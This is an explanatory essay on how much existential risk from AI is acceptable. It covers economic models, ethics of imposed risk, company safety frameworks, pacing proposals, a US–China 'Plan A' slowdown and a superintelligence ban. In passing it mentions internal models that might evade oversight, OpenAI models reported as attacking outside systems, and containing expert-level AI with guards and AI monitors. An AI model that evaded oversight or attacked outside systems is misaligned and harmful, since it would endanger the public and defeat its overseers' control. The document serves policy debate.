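How long the planner uses AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. In that case, the planner uses AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent.

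If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much as the one before. On Jones's scale, where death counts as 0, life at today's consumption is worth 6, life at double that is worth 6.5, and no amount of wealth can raise the value above 7. The planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent.

The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2 per cent, the expected loss from a year of AI is worth 12 per cent of consumption and the gain is only 10 per cent, so the planner never starts using AI, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones says both yearly risks are "completely made up". Poorer people would accept more danger, because extra consumption is worth more to them. If γ is 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only 2.5 times their yearly consumption, so even the 2 per cent risk would be worth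 taking for a while.

The assumed growth may also be too fast. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back growth, while the same dependence on weak links could bring the dangers sooner. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at programming to attack the financial system. If AI added 5 per cent growth a year instead of 10, the planner would not start even at a 1 per cent risk.

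#### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting if AI raises growth to 10 per cent, or if it makes consumption infinite immediately.

| | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
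| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and people live for 200 years | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, and people live for 200 years | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but doubling the length of life justifies a risk of more than a quarter. This is because each extra year of life has nearly full value, whereas extra consumption is worth less the more people already have. In the model, a death rate of 1 per cent and a discount rate of 1 per cent together reduce the weight of the future by 2 per cent a year. Halving the death rate lowers that to 1.5 per cent, which by itself justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 per cent.

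Jones prefers values of γ above 1, partly because a value of 1 or less would make infinite consumption worth any risk short of certain extinction. If γ is above 1, higher living standards are a poor reason to take a large risk with everyone's lives, and the main reason to take one would be medical advances.

With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen life, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if it does. Bostrom's 2003 argument also gives the future great weight, but it makes even a small risk hard to justify.

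The two results differ because Jones's planner must adopt AI now or never have it, so refusing it would deny longer lives to every later generation. Jones's simpler example assumes that the same number of people are born each year and that AI doubles how long they live. Without discounting, that benefit would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent. But if people could safely have the same benefit 100 years later, and humanity lasts 10,000 years, waiting would lose only 0.5 per cent of the total value. Adopting AI now would then justify an extra risk of only 0.5 per cent.

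Jones acknowledges that delay might make AI safer. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper by adding growth without AI and pauses for safety work. Houlden later found a coding error and reported that, with the corrected code, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

#### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much safety is worth. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

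In the main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even if future generations are given no weight, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Counting one future generation, as large as the present one, raises the best level to 29.5 per cent.

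Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, again ignoring future generations. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Nobody knows how effective such spending would be. Moreover, 15.8 per cent of American GDP is about $4.6 trillion a year, far more than safety researchers could use well today. In 2026 Jones wrote that $100 billion a year, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, would be easy to justify.

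### Alternatives to adding up expected value

In all these calculations, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Some people reject this method when extinction is a possible outcome, because the harm would be irreversible, because developers would impose it on others, or because nobody knows the probabilities.

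#### Precaution about irreversible harm

Even within ordinary economics, it can make sense to delay a technology that could do permanent damage until society knows more about it. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its costs are partly irreversible. Waiting preserves the option to launch later, which matters because society cannot undo a failed launch.

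A stricter rule, never to accept an avoidable risk of irreversible catastrophe, is hard to apply because delay also does irreversible harm, such as the deaths of people waiting for a cure. Forgoing AI could be hard to reverse too. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing superintelligence to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the background risk of extinction stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of dying out within a century and a 63 per cent chance within 1,000 years.

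The timing model can include the chance that a pause becomes permanent. In the model, waiting 39 years instead of 9 raised humanity's chance of a good outcome from 79 to 95 per cent. If a permanent ban counted as a total loss, a 17 per cent chance that the longer wait led to one would cancel this gain. But a ban would be less bad than that, since people could live well for centuries without superintelligence and could still change their minds. Precaution therefore supports a long pause that people can end more strongly than it supports a permanent ban.

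#### Limits on imposed risk

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge. This would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse. AI offers far larger benefits than five minutes, but it endangers eight billion people, and AI companies have not asked them. (Whether public consent could make the risk acceptable is a separate question.)

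One way to set a limit is to choose a "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson's is 2 per cent, because he thinks AI might save people from other threats. Häggström doesn't give his own figure but considers the current risk far above it, and thinks developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it. He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

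An obvious objection to a rule against imposing any risk of death on others is that it would forbid ordinary life. Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that drivers may run someone over and that anyone who talks to a friend may pass on the flu. People therefore still have to argue about how much risk is too much.

This argument rules out an absolute ban on imposing risk, but not a strict limit. Drivers mostly expose one another to similar dangers and share the benefits of the roads, whereas a few AI companies would be exposing everyone to a danger that most people had no part in creating. But patients whom AI could have helped may die while developers work to meet a limit. Defenders of a limit must therefore hold that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, or that the limit saves more lives than are lost through the delay.

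#### Doubt about invented probabilities

Small changes in guessed quantities can reverse the advice. In Jones's first model with γ at 1, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the best plan from 40 years of AI to none. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, published an early calculation in which faster AI progress could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to extreme risks, but the result was highly sensitive to quantities that are very difficult to estimate.

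Counting very large numbers of future people causes a further problem. Häggström notes that, on some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people might live in future, an extinction risk of 1 in 10³⁰ still gives an expected loss of trillions of lives. The chance that crossing a street starts a chain of events ending in global catastrophe is probably higher than that, so anyone who took the calculation literally would have to avoid even ordinary activities. Häggström has come to regard arguments about the distant future as unnecessary, since AI might kill people alive now.

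Many researchers put the risk from AI at several per cent or more, so the reasons to distrust sums based on minute probabilities don't apply to their estimates. Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the choice, because going ahead and waiting both expose people to dangers of unknown size. It is more useful to check which conclusions hold across many guesses. On the impersonal view, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, the best wait ranges from about 11 to about 170 years as the yearly cut in risk from safety work varies between 1 and 39 per cent. That range is too wide for the exact figure to be worth much, but the advice not to launch at once is fairly secure. It is less secure for people who count only those alive today, because their best choice can be an immediate launch.

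## Responsible development: proceeding, slowing or stopping

In AI policy, responsible development usually involves assessing a model's risks before releasing it, holding it back if it fails the tests, letting outsiders check the work, and reporting incidents. People in the debate rarely reject these duties, but they disagree about how much risk a developer may accept after carrying them out, and about whether anyone should be building more powerful systems yet.

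An assessment before public release can come too late. The main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was never on sale. Amodei therefore wants the law to require an assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally. If companies must hold back models that fail, someone also has to define failure in advance. Otherwise a company will decide what counts as failing when it already has a finished product and waiting customers.

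### Who decides what risk is acceptable

For now, AI companies mostly decide whether to proceed, slow down or stop. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft.

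Anthropic's reason was competition. Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite argues that Anthropic could always have revised its promises, but accepts that it had let people think of them as "binding ourselves to the mast". Competition can also raise standards under the new policy, because Anthropic promises to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

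OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise allows the company to adopt some measures only if other developers do.

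The law adds duties but doesn't limit risk. Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Companies that sign the EU Code agree to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risk acceptable, under criteria they write and justify themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both sets of rules, applies to models on the market and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight.

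| Framework | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | What happens if a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Some measures remain recommendations for the industry |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Google | It may not adopt some measures |
| SB 53 | The company, in its published framework | No exemption, but the company may revise its framework if it explains why |
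| EU Code | The company, which must justify its criteria | No exemption |

None of these frameworks sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe or a rule for weighing it against benefits. Benefits can still influence where a company sets its limits. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stopped while others continued, they would lose their ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit".

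A clause about rivals loosens a company's duties when competition is fiercest, which is also when those duties matter most. But a company can abandon a rigid promise when it becomes too hard to keep, as Anthropic did. OpenAI also began rewriting its framework in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had found that its upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities.

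Outside scrutiny has grown somewhat stronger. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. But the trust is part of Anthropic's structure, and the reviewers can only advise.

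### Proceeding with safeguards

Supporters of proceeding argue that safeguards can improve alongside the models, as they did in aviation, and that delay also harms people. Developers learn about faults by using real systems, and rules written years ago might have guarded against the wrong faults. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. If the risk is low now and people are already benefiting, a government could reasonably wait for stronger evidence before restricting developers.

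This is roughly the policy of the United States. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary pre-release review of the most capable models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

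Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that ignored an auditor's warning would not be breaking the law, though it might be embarrassed or provoke Congress into legislating. The signatories already disagree about what comes next. Amodei called the Accord "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

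Companies' own safeguards can fail even when people inside the company see the danger. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems. OpenAI already had a safety framework and strong commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. An outside evaluator might have pressed the warnings harder, but the Accord would still have allowed the company to reject them.

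### Pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei defends it by arguing that the odds of people losing control of a model can change, depending on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

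In his September essay, Amodei explains why he favours slowing down now but saw little sense in it in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models have the faults that researchers need to understand. He proposes that companies admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Under his proposal, democracies would then agree on common limits and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

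The November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. Besides risk assessments, it calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

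Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

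Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, estimated the effects with the group's forecasting model. The table gives the median results from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
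| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3½–5 months respectively |

The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving algorithms with their existing models, then train a better model in January than they could have in November. Lifland thinks the estimate of the resulting delay is slightly too low. The estimate also doesn't account for part of the six-week delay's purpose, which is to give Anthropic time to prepare security for the new weights before they exist.

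Waiting periods have a larger effect but a similar weakness. Researchers would carry on with the best model they were allowed to use, which would be only slightly behind the newest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Neither a 60-day rule nor anything Anthropic has done so far would come close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for.

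Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After the 14-day pledge, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) raised the slower speed to 85. The comparison works if developers will never be able to see the danger before they reach it. If safety research can make the danger visible, slowing down has some value, though slowing by so little would still be an odd choice.

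#### Who would do the pacing

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects less to the speed of AI development than to who controls it. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. Without that, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Evaluators paid far less than the company staff they work beside would also be tempted to apply for jobs at the company.

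In his November essay, Amodei addresses part of this by calling for a law. A regulator that could block a training run would have power over Anthropic that METR lacks today. But Karpf's point about money would still apply if the companies paid the evaluators, and the proposals so far don't specify who would pay them.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests rules that would slow companies much more. One option is to make companies spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Companies could cheat by calling capabilities research "safety", but publishing it would give the results to their competitors. Another option is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

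The group would prefer a direct limit on risk, if regulators could run such a system competently. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would enforce a ceiling of, for example, 1 per cent a month. Three companies at that ceiling would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent in about 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹). The group chose the figure to illustrate a world where racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversible takeover and the United States can reduce that to about 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

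Someone who believes numbers like these would see pacing AI development within one country as an emergency measure. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China allows.

### Holding superintelligence off until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, describes a much longer delay, in which a verified slowdown by the United States and China postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, explains how the plan would work.

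The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres large enough to use a power station's output. The group estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of them. The chips would go to data centres that both sides could inspect, so neither would have to trust the other. Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities.

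The plan is to pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Guards, restricted network connections and monitoring by other AI systems would contain these models while they worked on alignment, medicine and much else. The models would not need to be fully aligned at first, because they would still be weak enough to contain. The best argument for the plan is that people could have most of the benefits of advanced AI during the delay, including many cures, and would build superintelligence only after years of work with systems close to it.

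Waiting much longer would create other risks. Arms treaties tend to break down within a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country could also use its hidden 1.5 per cent of chips to build dangerous AI, which the group thinks would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups build dangerous AI too.

The most serious objection is that if the deal fails, the computing power built up in the meantime could make an intelligence explosion much faster. Plan A holds back software but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that, on the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. It would therefore be about 25 times as fast by 2033 and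 about 600 times as fast by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

Plan A would let each country destroy the other's computing power if the other cheated. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. A country that destroyed the other's data centres would expect to lose its own in return. Forethought doubts that a president would order this, since it would wreck much of the economy without helping the country win the race that had just begun. It suggests limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy them.

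How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the plan. A faster race is hardly worse if a race would almost certainly end in extinction anyway, but if the risk of extinction would be 10 per cent, trying Plan A and failing could leave people much worse off than never trying it.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies lawmakers in Britain and elsewhere, has proposed preventing superintelligence for 20 years while countries build institutions that could manage it.

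*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would cap the scale of AI training, track chips, check how people use them, and restrict research that could get around the cap. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

The best argument for a ban starts from MIRI's point that people could not learn from a failure that killed them. They would need to know how to make a superintelligence safe before building it, and no one can say when they will know this. A ban puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. It also removes the need to decide every few months whether a slightly more capable model is still safe.

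MIRI's researchers concede that the ban in their proposed treaty would mean forgoing beneficial AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information and creating some openings for authoritarian power. They consider these drawbacks less serious than the danger of racing. People who are ill now might weigh them differently, especially if the cures they need depend on more capable AI.

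Enforcement would also get harder every year. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that limits on data centres would fail if researchers published an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the sharing of such research, but Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. He still calls a ban like the one MIRI proposes a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

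The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague. Researchers have never agreed about the risk, and a few determined sceptics could prevent a consensus indefinitely. A ban without a workable test for ending it could become permanent by default, which even many people who fear superintelligence would regret.

### Should a careful company stay at the frontier?

Anthropic was founded by people who feared the technology they went on to build. Lawfare quotes the company's explanation that this is "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks it better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The argument needs at least four premises:

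- Other developers would build equally powerful systems at about the same time if the careful company stopped.
- The careful company's systems are safer than the ones they displace, or its example makes other companies safer.
- It has to be at or near the frontier to have this effect.
- Its presence does not speed up the race so much that the extra danger cancels the gain.

Amodei's evidence for the second premise is the "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies become much more interested in adopting it. Anthropic has also given up some commercial advantage. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that it held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure about the model's safety. These examples make the premise plausible,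 though they come from Amodei, who has the most reason to believe it.

He admits that the third and fourth premises are in tension, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also makes the whole field move faster. He adds that a company can still have some influence when it is behind. Drawing on that admission, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic's example draws others into both a race to superintelligence and a race to better safety, and even the best safety practices are inadequate, then this is a bad trade. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic could give up the lead and keep much of its influence.

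A rough calculation shows how much influence a careful newcomer would need for the argument to hold. Suppose three companies each run a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a month, and a fourth joins with half that risk. Over 17 months the combined risk rises from 40 to 45 per cent, even though the newcomer is the most careful of the four. To cancel the increase, the newcomer's example would have to lead each of the others to cut its risk by about a sixth. The cut would have to be larger if the newcomer's arrival also made them hurry, and smaller if it drew customers and researchers away from a careless company that then dropped out.

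The first premise, that AI will be built anyway, is partly self-fulfilling, because each company can cite the others as a reason to continue. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

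#### What agreement with China would change

People who think stopping would be pointless most often cite China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the AI Futures Project puts the lead at about 4 to 8 months.

But Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms that Americans discovered. The AI Futures Project therefore estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up. If the United States races instead, both countries might reach superhuman AI at nearly the same time, because American companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. Slowing down while improving security could even increase the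 American lead at the superhuman level, where it matters most.

The United States could therefore slow down for perhaps a year with little harm to its strategic position, whatever China did. An agreement that both sides could verify might allow them to slow down for years or decades. It would also remove the first premise of the race argument, because a careful company could stop without giving up the lead to someone else.

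Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then negotiate, and if China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei would keep developing AI while maintaining export controls on chips and pursuing coordination. So far, he notes, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

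A pause would give China a reason to believe US warnings, but it would also use up part of the American lead before China had promised anything. An agreement also has risks for the United States. Forethought warns that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in chips and algorithms, making it more likely to win if the deal collapsed.

### Who may accept the risk

In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

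These answers count against the claim that companies are giving the public what it wants. They are less useful for choosing between pacing, a delay until 2040 and a ban, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could favour any of the three. They also do not show what people would give up. A person who is worried about extinction might still accept some risk for a cure that a relative needs.

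Haggstrom's standard is the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. It would be hard to meet because no institution exists that could ask for that consent. Governments accept risks on their citizens' behalf when they license a nuclear power station or approve a vaccine, and people who object can go to court, claim compensation or vote for someone else. Those remedies would be worthless after a permanent loss of control, so the usual procedures for approving a risky technology give too little protection against this risk.

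A stronger procedure would at least make someone answerable for a stated level of risk. If a legislature adopted a risk ceiling of 1 per cent a month, its members would have to tell voters what that added up to over time and defend it against waiting. At present, a company's leaders can make the same choice without stating any figure.

Even then, most of the people at risk would have no say. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's population, and only one of them holds free elections. Under Plan A, other countries would be what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in exchange for access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, but would have no power to refuse the risk.
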